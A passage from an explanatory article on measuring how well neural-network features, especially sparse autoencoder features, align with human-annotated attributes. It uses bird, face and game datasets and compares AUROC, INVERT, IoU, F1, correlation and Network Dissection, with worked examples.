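# Measuring how well learned features match human-annotated attributes

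## Learned features, annotated attributes and the task of comparing them

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but some of them vary with properties that people can name, such as a colour, a texture or an object. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, want to know how closely the numbers match these properties. One way to measure this is to take inputs that people have labelled for the properties and calculate how well an internal number predicts each label.

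*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that breaks down one layer of CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions, into 24,576 separate features. Selecting the blue feathers of a blue jay in one photograph brings up features that respond to similar colouring in others. Suppose that another feature takes a high value on a few dozen photographs, most of which show a bird with bars across its wing, and that annotators who know nothing of the model have labelled every photograph in the collection as having or lacking a "striped wing". An *alignment score* is any number that expresses how well the feature predicts that label. Someone who looks only at the photographs with the highest values will miss every striped wing on which the feature stayed at zero, but a score can count those as well.

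### What counts as a learned feature

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a "unit" as any function that maps an input to a single number. A *learned feature* is a unit learned without attribute labels. The simplest example is a neuron. Running a thousand photographs through the network gives a thousand values for that neuron, and these values are the only information about the neuron that an alignment score uses.

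Neurons often make poor candidates for learned features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. If this is right, researchers should look for directions in the space of activations (the values of all the neurons in a layer, taken together), where a single neuron is only one direction among many.

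Several methods search for such directions without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are statistically independent. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that sparse coding requires only a few components to be active at a time. The choice of method affects scoring. For example, a principal component takes positive and negative values, so an attribute may correspond to either end, and a scorer has to check both.

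A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations using the attribute labels, so it does not belong on this list. According to *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), probes measure how well a property can be predicted from the whole representation, while the features of a sparse autoencoder are meant to isolate information in pieces that people can identify individually. A probe is therefore a useful ceiling for alignment scores.

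### How a sparse autoencoder computes its features

Most recent work on alignment scores concerns *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger, already trained model as a combination of a few features out of a big dictionary. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activations for one input, a vector of $D$ numbers. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the SAE computes

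$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

The encoder, on the left, shifts the activations by a learned bias $\mathbf{b}$, compares the result with one learned direction per feature, and passes each comparison through a function $\sigma$ that sets low values to zero. The output $\mathbf{z}$ has $L$ entries, one for each feature in the dictionary, and $L$ is usually larger than $D$. Bricken's team, for example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activations by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value in $\mathbf{z}$.

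Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the sum of all feature values at a price $\lambda$, and it is the reason that most values are exactly zero. To see why, take a single feature whose direction has length one, and let $a$ be the extent of the activations along that direction. The best value of the feature minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ subject to $z \ge 0$, and the solution is

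$$z = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

Any feature with less than $\lambda/2$ to contribute would add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so its value is exactly zero. A penalty on the square of $z$ would instead give $a/(1+\lambda)$, which is small but not zero. Cunningham's team also hold each feature's direction at a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and stretching the directions to compensate.

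The formula also shows that the penalty makes every surviving value $\lambda/2$ too low. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this bias with the TopK rule, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate cut-off for each feature. With TopK, the choice of $k$ sets the sparsity directly. Klotz's group mostly use $k = 32$, so fewer than 1% of the 4,096 features in their largest dictionary are active on any image.

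Neither loss uses labels such as "bird" or "striped". The SAE is trained only to reproduce activations using few active features, so whether any of those features matches a human label has to be checked after training.

### Attributes, prevalence and the confusion table

An *attribute* is a property that each input either has or lacks. For a collection of photographs, it can be written as a column of ones and zeros, with one entry per photograph. The attribute's *prevalence* is the share of ones.

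To compare a feature with such a column by counting, one must first turn the feature's values into ones and zeros too. For an SAE the obvious rule is that a feature *fires* whenever its value is above zero, and Klotz and colleagues use it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, instead set the cut-off at a fraction of the feature's maximum value and try ten fractions from 0 to 0.9. Either way, every input lands in one of four cells, which together make up the *confusion table*. Here it is for an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a striped wing:

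| | Striped wing | No striped wing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| Feature does not fire | 40 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) |

The prevalence is 10%. *Precision* is the share of firings that occur on photographs with the attribute, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of striped wings on which the feature fires, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Neither calculation includes the 880 photographs in the last cell. This exclusion is useful because a feature that never fired would still agree with the annotators on 900 of the 1,000 photographs.

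Precision and recall fail in opposite ways, as a small example from Oikarinen's group makes clear. Take six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a feature that fires on the three pets. Against the attribute "dog" its recall is perfect, but its precision is only 0.67, because it also fires on the cat. Against "animal" its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.5. Only "pet" gets full marks on both. (Readers who go to the original will find the two names swapped. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the attribute as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the thing to predict, so their "recall" is precision in the usual sense for this problem.)

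Precision is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. Bricken and colleagues examined a language-model feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so it was about 600 times as common among those tokens as in the training data overall. For an attribute with a prevalence of 80%, a precision of 81% would be barely better than chance. The on/off rule also discards information about how strongly a feature fires. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic where this feature was barely active, compared with 98% where its value exceeded 5.

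Each pair of a feature and an attribute gets one score, and the scores for all pairs form a *score matrix*, with a row for each feature and a column for each attribute. The 24,576 features of the CLIP example and the 312 attributes of the standard bird dataset would give about 7.7 million scores. *From Core to Detail* (2026) computes such a matrix for photographs of faces, scoring every component of several models, including PCA, against each of 40 attributes.

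One can read the matrix by column or by row. Karvonen's team search each column for the feature that best predicts a given attribute. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) searches each row for the attribute that best fits a given component. The results can differ a lot. A dictionary of thousands of features may contain a good match for each of the 40 face attributes and still consist mostly of features that match none of them, if only because nobody annotated what those features respond to.

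### The labelled data

Much of the work on vision models relies on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took its 312 binary attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark them on every image. The attributes fall into 28 groups, most of which concern the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Since a bird usually shows only one or two options in a group, the average image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, a mean prevalence near 10%.

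Two studies that use CUB may be using different labels. The original labels describe individual images, and each includes a code for how certain the annotator was. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as black-winged. They also cut the list to 112 attributes, and later work often uses their version. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet, which many vision models are trained on.

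CelebA is the usual source of annotated attributes for faces. MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, and each photograph is labelled for 40 attributes, from "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat" to "pointy nose" and "attractive". A professional labelling company made the labels, and according to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), the only description of how it did so is a single sentence in the original paper. That paper, *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), also reports an early observation of the kind that alignment scores are meant to make precise. When face images were sorted by the response of single neurons in a network trained only to tell people apart, some neurons followed gender or race.

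COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has no attribute labels in the strict sense. Researchers use its 80 object classes instead, so they treat "contains a chair" as an attribute like "striped wing". COCO images are busier than those in CUB, often showing several objects, and the categories are coarser and easier to tell apart.

The labels in all these collections depend on a person's judgement of a picture, whereas labels for board games can be computed. Karvonen and colleagues use two language models trained on written lists of moves, one from 16 million human games of chess and the other from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Neither model is shown a board, but the moves determine the position completely, so a short program can compute whether "there is a knight on F3" is true at any point in a game. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such properties for chess,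 and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello. They also include some strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. Because the labels contain no errors of perception, such errors can't explain a disagreement between a feature and a label.

### What the score is for

People who train SAEs want alignment scores because they cannot tell which SAE is better. The training loss is not enough to decide, because an SAE can reconstruct activations very accurately with features that nobody can interpret. Bricken's team wrote that they had spent "quite some time" looking for a simple number to guide their work and had found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on a mixture of signals, the first of which was whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection.

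This kind of inspection does not scale. Karvonen's team trained more than 500 SAEs for each of their two games, and a single dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features. With annotated data, people label the images once, and every later SAE can use the same labels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses annotated datasets for this reason, and Klotz's group set out to measure alignment without user studies. Measuring alignment this way requires only one number per input, so it also puts neurons, principal components and SAE features on the same scale.

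Researchers disagree about what such a score should measure. Some consider a feature good if it ranks inputs correctly, with higher values on photographs that show a striped wing than on those that do not. They usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with the attribute gets a higher value than a random photograph without it. Others apply a stricter standard, that the feature should be active where the attribute is present and nowhere else, and measure the overlap or correlation between the two. Still others no longer expect a single feature to match a whole attribute. Klotz and colleagues point out that "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, so they score small groups of features together.

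## The view that a good feature ranks inputs correctly: AUROC

Any score based on the confusion table needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can decide which feature best matches "striped wing". Some researchers instead judge features by how they *rank* inputs, which requires no cut-off. To them, it doesn't matter whether a photograph of a striped wing gets the value 0.3 or 30, as long as photographs without one get lower values. They usually measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers call AUC.

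### Two ways to compute it

To compute AUROC, pair every input that has the attribute with every input that lacks it. The score is the share of pairs in which the input with the attribute gets the higher value, and a tie counts as half a win. If the feature takes the values $p_1, \dots, p_{N_+}$ on the inputs with the attribute and $n_1, \dots, n_{N_-}$ on the others, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > n_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = n_j]\right).$$

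*CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, which grades predictions about genetic variants, uses the same definition of AUROC, in which a tie counts as one half.

Suppose a feature has the values 2.1, 0.8 and 0 on three striped wings and 1.0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on five other photographs, which makes 15 pairs of a striped wing and another photograph. The wing at 2.1 has the higher value in all five of its pairs. The wing at 0.8 is higher than the four zeros but lower than the 1.0. The wing at 0 is lower than the 1.0 and ties with the four zeros. Each tie counts as half, so the four ties add 2. The total is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, so the AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73.

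The name comes from a second definition, the area under a curve. To draw the curve, we start with a cut-off so high that the feature never fires and lower it step by step. At each step we plot the *true positive rate* (recall) against the *false positive rate*, the share of inputs without the attribute on which the feature fires. In the example, the curve climbs from (0, 0) to (0, 1/3), moves right to (1/5, 1/3) and climbs to (1/5, 2/3). It then runs diagonally to (1, 1), because the last step adds all five inputs with value zero at once. The first fifth of the width has height 1/3 and contributes 1/15. The rest has an average height of 5/6 and contributes 10/15, so the area is again 11/15. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models of where species live, explains that tied values produce diagonal segments and that the area under the curve, diagonals included, equals the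 pairwise count.

### The case for ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of a feature's values, so any strictly increasing transformation of the feature leaves the score unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance among the reasons for AUROC's popularity. It helps when comparing features from different sources, since a neuron, a principal component and an SAE feature can have different scales. It also makes the bias from an L1 penalty harmless, since subtracting a constant from two values that remain nonzero does not change which is larger.

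Another advantage is that chance is 0.5 whatever the prevalence, because every pair contains exactly one input with the attribute. Consider again the feature that fires on 60 of 100 striped wings and 20 of 900 other photographs. If someone adds nine more copies of each photograph without a striped wing, the false positives rise from 20 to 200 and precision falls from 0.75 to 0.23. The AUROC stays where it was. One can therefore put "striped wing" and a much more common attribute side by side without first working out what a useless feature would score on each. (The same property is the root of AUROC's trouble with rare attributes.)

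The last advantage is a significance test that needs no extra work. The number of wins, before the division by $N_+N_-$, is the $U$ statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether two groups of numbers come from the same distribution. If a feature has nothing to do with the attribute and no values tie, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N_+ + N_- + 1}{12\,N_+N_-}}.$$

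For 100 photographs with the attribute and 900 without, the standard deviation of AUROC for an unrelated feature is about 0.03, so a score of 0.52 could easily be chance, while a score of 0.65 is very unlikely to be. *VFUSE* (2026) applies the test to all 12,288 features of an SAE trained on a protein model to find features that mark virulence, and corrects for the number of tests.

AUROC can miss a real relationship, though, if the relationship changes direction. *Effect of non-linearity of a predictor on the shape and magnitude* finds that a U-shaped relationship pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a principal component takes the values −3, −2, 2 and 3 on inputs with an attribute and −1, 0 and 1 on the others. Distance from zero separates the two groups perfectly, but the AUROC is 0.5.

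### Ties and sparse features

An SAE feature is exactly zero on most inputs, so most of the pairs are ties. Take a feature that fires on a share $r$ of the inputs with the attribute and on none of the others. It wins a share $r$ of the pairs and ties the rest, so

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A feature that fires only on striped wings has an AUROC of 0.80 if it fires on 60% of them and 0.55 if it fires on 10%. The second score is close to chance, even though the feature never fires in error.

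The score therefore depends heavily on how a study counts ties. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) print the formula with a strict inequality, which gives ties no credit. The feature with values 2.1, 0.8 and 0 then scores 9/15, or 0.60, instead of 0.73. If the printed formula were applied to an SAE, there would also be no fixed chance level. A feature that never fires would score 0, and one that fires at random on 1% of inputs would score about 0.01.

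The omission is harmless for neurons whose values are rarely equal. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same strict formula to test descriptions of neurons. It generates images from a description and checks whether the neuron ranks them above ordinary photographs. On output neurons of four image classifiers, correct descriptions averaged 0.98 to 0.99 and random ones 0.44 to 0.49, so chance was still near 0.5.

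Ties also settle what AUROC means for a feature that is only ever on or off. Let $t$ be its true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. It wins a pair when it fires on the input with the attribute and not on the other, which has probability $t(1-f)$. It ties when it fires on both or on neither. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}.$$

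For the striped-wing feature, $t$ is 0.60 and $f$ is 20/900, or about 0.022, which gives 0.789.

How strongly that feature fires has almost no effect on its AUROC. Strength matters only for pairs in which the feature fires on both inputs, which are a share $tf$ of all pairs, here 1.3%. If the feature ordered all these pairs correctly, its AUROC would rise to 0.796. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken's team studied was far more reliable when it fired strongly, but this would barely affect its AUROC. So although not having to choose a cut-off is useful for neurons and principal components, it is much less useful for a sparse feature. Training has already put a cut-off at zero, and AUROC mostly measures how well that cut-off works.

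AUROC can rank features in a surprising order. A feature that fires on 20% of striped wings and nowhere else scores 0.60, while one that fires on 70% of striped wings and 30% of everything else scores 0.70. At a prevalence of 10%, only about a fifth of the photographs on which the second feature fires show a striped wing. Whether the order is right depends on what the feature is for. Someone who wants to find most of the striped wings may prefer the second feature, but someone who looked at the photographs it fires on would not call it a striped-wing feature.

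### Scores below 0.5

A feature can also have lower values where an attribute is present, which puts its AUROC below 0.5. As *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes, reversing the sign of a measurement turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so one can treat the larger of the two as the measurement's performance, which is called folding.

Folding is right for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, but it is harder to defend for SAE features. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 photographs show a plain wing, and that a feature fires on exactly those 500. Against "striped wing" it has $t = 0$ and $f = 500/900$, so its AUROC is 0.22. Folding turns this into 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 of the feature that fires on striped wings. A plain wing is evidence against stripes, so the high score is correct in that sense, but a table of best matches would list a plain-wing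 feature under "striped wing". This could happen often in CUB, where the options for one body part mostly exclude each other. Folding also lifts the score of pure noise slightly above 0.5, since deviations from 0.5 in either direction now raise the score.

*PEAK* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, scores each selected SAE feature with a directional AUC, which measures whether the feature is more active for prompts that ask for nudity than for prompts that do not. Keeping the sign in this way seems the better convention for features that are zero by default.

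### INVERT

The most thorough attempt to build an interpretability method on AUROC is INVERT (Inverse Recognition), which Bykov's team published in 2023. Given a neuron and a set of labelled images, it searches that neuron's row of the score matrix for the concept with the highest AUROC.

A single label may be too narrow, since a neuron may respond to both dogs and llamas. INVERT therefore also tries combinations built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "dog OR llama". The ImageNet experiments used 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "motor vehicle". These 1,473 concepts yield about 100 billion formulas with three terms, too many to try, so INVERT uses a beam search. It scores every concept and every negated concept and keeps the best few. It then joins each of these to every concept and negation by AND or by OR, keeps the best few results, and repeats until the formulas reach the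 chosen length. If it keeps the best three, each step takes fewer than 18,000 evaluations.

Without added constraints, the search tends to return very narrow concepts. For a neuron that fires equally on ten of the 1,000 classes and on nothing else, the ideal description is all ten classes joined by OR, which has an AUROC of 1. But any one of the ten already scores 0.995, because the other nine make up less than 1% of the images it is compared against. A real neuron does not respond to all ten equally, so the class it responds to most strongly may well score higher alone than the full list does.

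To counter this, Bykov and colleagues let the user set a minimum *concept fraction*, their name for prevalence. Raising the minimum lowers the AUROC, as they show with one neuron in ResNet18, an image classifier. The best three-term formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUROC of 0.96. With a minimum of 0.5%, the formula covered recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, and the AUROC was 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it covered public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUROC fell to 0.82. They found the same trade-off in 50 randomly chosen neurons from each of four classifiers. AUROC alone is not enough to determine which of the three descriptions is right, so the choice depends on the user's minimum.

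Longer formulas can also inflate AUROC. On a set of images labelled with 1,105 concepts, the best single concept for each neuron in one late layer of ResNet18 had an average AUROC of 0.896. Adding a second term raised the average to 0.997. The search probably found combinations that describe only a handful of images, all of which happened to have high values, since it would be strange if nearly every neuron in the layer detected some two-term concept almost perfectly.

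The significance test offers little protection against this. In the paper's illustration, it rejects a deliberately poor description of a neuron, with a p-value of 0.35, and accepts INVERT's own, with a p-value below 0.005. But each ImageNet class has only 50 images in the set used, against 49,950 others, so the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.04, and an AUROC of 0.58 would pass at the usual 5% level. The test also assumes that someone chose the concept beforehand, whereas INVERT picks the best of thousands.

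Classifier output neurons provide better evidence because each was trained to detect one known class. Bykov's team counted how often INVERT and Network Dissection each named the correct class. Network Dissection is an older method that checks whether a neuron is active in the part of the image where the concept appears.

| Images | Model | INVERT | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | MaskRCNN ResNet50 FPN | 98.77% | 95.06% |
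| COCO | FCN ResNet50 | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 73.2% | 19.2% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 82.2% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet161 | 86.9% | 19.1% |

The huge gap on ImageNet is an unfair comparison of the two criteria. A classifier's output neuron gives one number for the whole image, so it has no active region to compare, and only rectangular bounding boxes were available in place of outlines. In the first two rows, where the models label individual pixels and Network Dissection has the data it needs, the two methods score nearly the same. The table does show that INVERT gets comparable results from image labels alone, which are much cheaper to collect than outlines. It also shows that, even under good conditions, AUROC ranked an incorrect concept first for about a quarter of ResNet18's output neurons.

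A method of this kind can only choose from the labels it has. For example, INVERT first labelled one ResNet18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov's team then added 100 images with artificial watermarks, half in Chinese characters and half in Latin script, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. This neuron was one of the three with the most weight in the model's decision that an image shows a carton.

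The neurons that INVERT picks partly carry over to new images. For each of 46 object classes in another dataset, Caltech101, the team took the neuron with the highest AUROC for the closest ImageNet concept and used it as a classifier, without any training. These neurons classified 40% to 63% of images correctly, depending on the model, compared with 2% for guessing and 92% to 98% for a trained linear layer.

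AUROC and overlap often give the same neuron different labels. Bykov's team compared INVERT with Network Dissection, which maximises the overlap between the active region and the concept's outline. Network Dissection labelled one ResNet18 neuron "car", while INVERT labelled it "ocean". The neuron's overlap with "ocean" was zero, yet several of the images with the highest values showed the sea. Among concepts with at least some overlap, the correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the layer. Bykov's team treat cases like the "ocean" neuron as evidence against overlap, but a method that selects by AUROC will look good when it is judged by AUROC or by a glance at the top images. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, where INVERT got the best AUROC on most models but CLIP-Dissect did better on the convolutional networks by the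 difference in average activation.

### Finding the best feature for an attribute

Most other studies search each column of the score matrix for the feature that best ranks inputs by that column's attribute. In an early example, *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) built a module that rotates the axes of a layer during training until each axis lines up with a labelled concept, such as "airplane". Because training uses the labels, such an axis is closer to a linear probe than to a learned feature. To score each axis, they computed the AUROC on test images of cropped objects from the 80 COCO classes, with the target class as positive and the other 79 as negative. They call this score *concept purity*.

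Chen and colleagues also scored every filter of an ordinary network and kept the best one for each concept. This "Best Filter" baseline measures how well ordinary learned features align with the concepts, and the trained axes generally beat it. However, an axis can have high "purity" even if it responds to more than one concept. If all 80 classes were the same size, an axis that responded equally to airplanes and birds would still have a purity of 0.99 for "airplane".

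*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik et al., 2024) reports the same kind of maximum for directions that several label-free methods found in CLIP. On computer-generated images of coloured shapes, PCA reached at least 0.97 for each of three colours and three shapes. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, did as well on the shapes but reached only 0.76 to 0.80 on the colours.

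They then tested whether the directions could be combined, so that the scores for "red" and "sphere" together would identify red spheres. Features that ranked single attributes well did not always work well together. One form of matrix factorisation had averaged 0.907 on the six basic concepts, but its average precision on combinations was 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the team's own method.

Their results for a subset of 261 CUB photographs show how much the treatment of sign can matter. The same matrix factorisation has maximum AUROCs between 0.07 and 0.17 for the six colours and sizes, reported without comment. If these figures are correct, the method's directions rank the birds very well but in reverse order, and folding would lift it from last place to second among the methods that extract directions. But scores this far below chance could just as well come from an error in sign or in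 the handling of ties. Random directions score up to 0.93 in the same table, so even a high maximum is weak evidence until it is compared with what chance alone would produce.

Labels for Othello boards contain no errors. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on each layer of an eight-layer model that predicts Othello moves. For each of ten random starts, they took the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of a square (empty, own disc or opponent's disc) and counted how often each square came up. The most common squares in the first layer were mostly corners and edges, while central squares came up more often in some later layers. They give no reason for choosing 0.7. For an on/off feature, an AUROC of 0.7 means that the true positive rate is 40 percentage points above the false positive rate, which is a low bar for saying that a feature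 represents a square.

The team set a stricter cut-off of 0.8 for *stability*, meaning that a disc can no longer be flipped. They treated features as on or off here, so the best score, 0.95 for one corner in the second layer, means that the feature was on 90 percentage points more often when that corner held a stable disc than when it didn't. Another feature in that layer passed the cut-off for 24 squares. Du and colleagues suspect that such features may reflect simpler things, such as which corners and edges are occupied. The features could also reflect the stage of the game, since stable discs stay stable and their number can only grow.

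Chen's team and Stein's both describe picking the highest-scoring feature without setting aside separate images for the choice, which inflates the winning score. *D-Scope* (2026) avoids this by picking the feature with the highest AUROC on one labelled set, out of 18,432 features from an image generator, and reporting that feature's AUROC on another. It also tests whether the result depends on how it reduces a feature's values across the regions of an image to one number, a choice every study of image features has to make. An average over the whole image can hide a small striped wing, while a maximum can reflect a single stray patch, so the ranking may change with the method. *D-Scope* tried five pooling sizes from 4 to 1,024, and the same feature won each time, with an AUROC of 0.979 or 0.980 on the second set.

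## The view that a feature should fire exactly where the attribute is: overlap and correlation

An SAE feature at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so "on" and "off" are real states of the feature, and people describe it by the inputs that turn it on. Someone who sees a "striped wing" feature fire on a photograph will conclude that the model has detected a striped wing there. If most of the firings occur on plain wings, this conclusion will usually be wrong, even if the feature ranks the whole collection well. Researchers who take this view want false alarms to count against a feature, and they give it little or no credit for the many photographs on which it is correctly off.

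### Four scores that penalise false alarms

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of inputs where the feature fires and the attribute is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, uses the same three cells of the confusion table:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The striped-wing feature with 60 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 false negatives has an IoU of 60/120, or 0.50, and an F1 of 120/180, or 0.67. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by $TP+FP+FN$ gives

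$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}},$$

which rises whenever IoU rises. The two scores therefore put all pairs of features and attributes in the same order, and a search for the best match gives the same answer with either. Their averages can still disagree. Suppose one SAE has best IoUs of 0.50 and 0.50 on two attributes, and another has 0.10 and 0.95. The second has the higher average IoU (0.525 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.58).

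AUPRC needs no single cut-off. We lower the cut-off step by step, as with AUROC, but plot precision against recall. With the usual step rule, the area is the sum of each gain in recall times the precision at that step. Take the feature from the AUROC example, with values of 2.1, 0.8 and 0 on three photographs of striped wings and 1.0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on five other photographs. Precision is 1 when the cut-off reaches the first wing and 2/3 when it reaches the second. The cut-off reaches the third wing only at zero, where all eight photographs count as firings and precision is 3/8. Each wing adds 1/3 to recall, so the AUPRC is (1 + 2/3 + 3/8)/3, or 0.68.

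The fourth score is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the feature's values and the column of ones and zeros. Statisticians call this special case the *point-biserial correlation*. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the feature's mean values with and without the attribute, $s$ is its standard deviation over all inputs and $\pi$ is the prevalence, then

$$r = \frac{m_1-m_0}{s}\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

An unrelated feature has a correlation near zero at any prevalence, and the sign shows whether a feature fires more when the attribute is present or when it is absent. Correlation also depends on how strongly a feature fires, which IoU and F1 ignore once the cut-off is fixed, so a single extreme value can change it a lot. If the one false alarm in the small example had a value of 10 instead of 1.0, the correlation would fall from 0.52 to −0.15, while AUROC would only fall from 0.73 to 0.67 and IoU would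 not change.

These scores can rank features in the opposite order from AUROC. The table compares the two features that AUROC ranked in a surprising order, again for 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a striped wing.

| | Fires on 20% of striped wings and nothing else | Fires on 70% of striped wings and 30% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
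| AUPRC | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Correlation | 0.43 | 0.25 |

All four scores are higher for the first feature, but IoU and F1 are only slightly higher. The second feature has 270 false alarms, but it misses only 30 striped wings while the first misses 80, which nearly offsets the false alarms in these two scores. Correlation would be a better measure here for someone who cares mainly about false alarms.

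### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) popularized scoring network units by overlap. They worked with convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a grid of values, one for each region of the image. They could therefore check whether a unit was active in the right part of an image, as well as on the right images.

They first combined five labelled datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Annotators had outlined most concepts pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel.

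The scoring then takes four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's value at every position.
2. Find the cut-off that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the value reaches the cut-off.
4. For each concept, add up the overlap between the marked pixels and the annotated ones over all images, and divide by the sum of the unions.

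The last step gives one IoU for the whole dataset, so an image with a large airplane counts for more than one with a small airplane. The sums include only images that have some label in the concept's category, because an image without texture labels, for example, gives no evidence about textures. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau's team report that other cut-offs change how many detectors each network has, but the ranking of the networks remains stable.

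To check the labels, they showed workers on Mechanical Turk the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They did this for AlexNet, an image classifier, and only for units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of phrases written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) add that the labels were less descriptive for textures. One unit that people described as detecting windows got the label "chequered".

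The score does measure something about individual units. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer contains the same information, so a linear probe would do equally well on both.

### How low is an IoU of 0.3?

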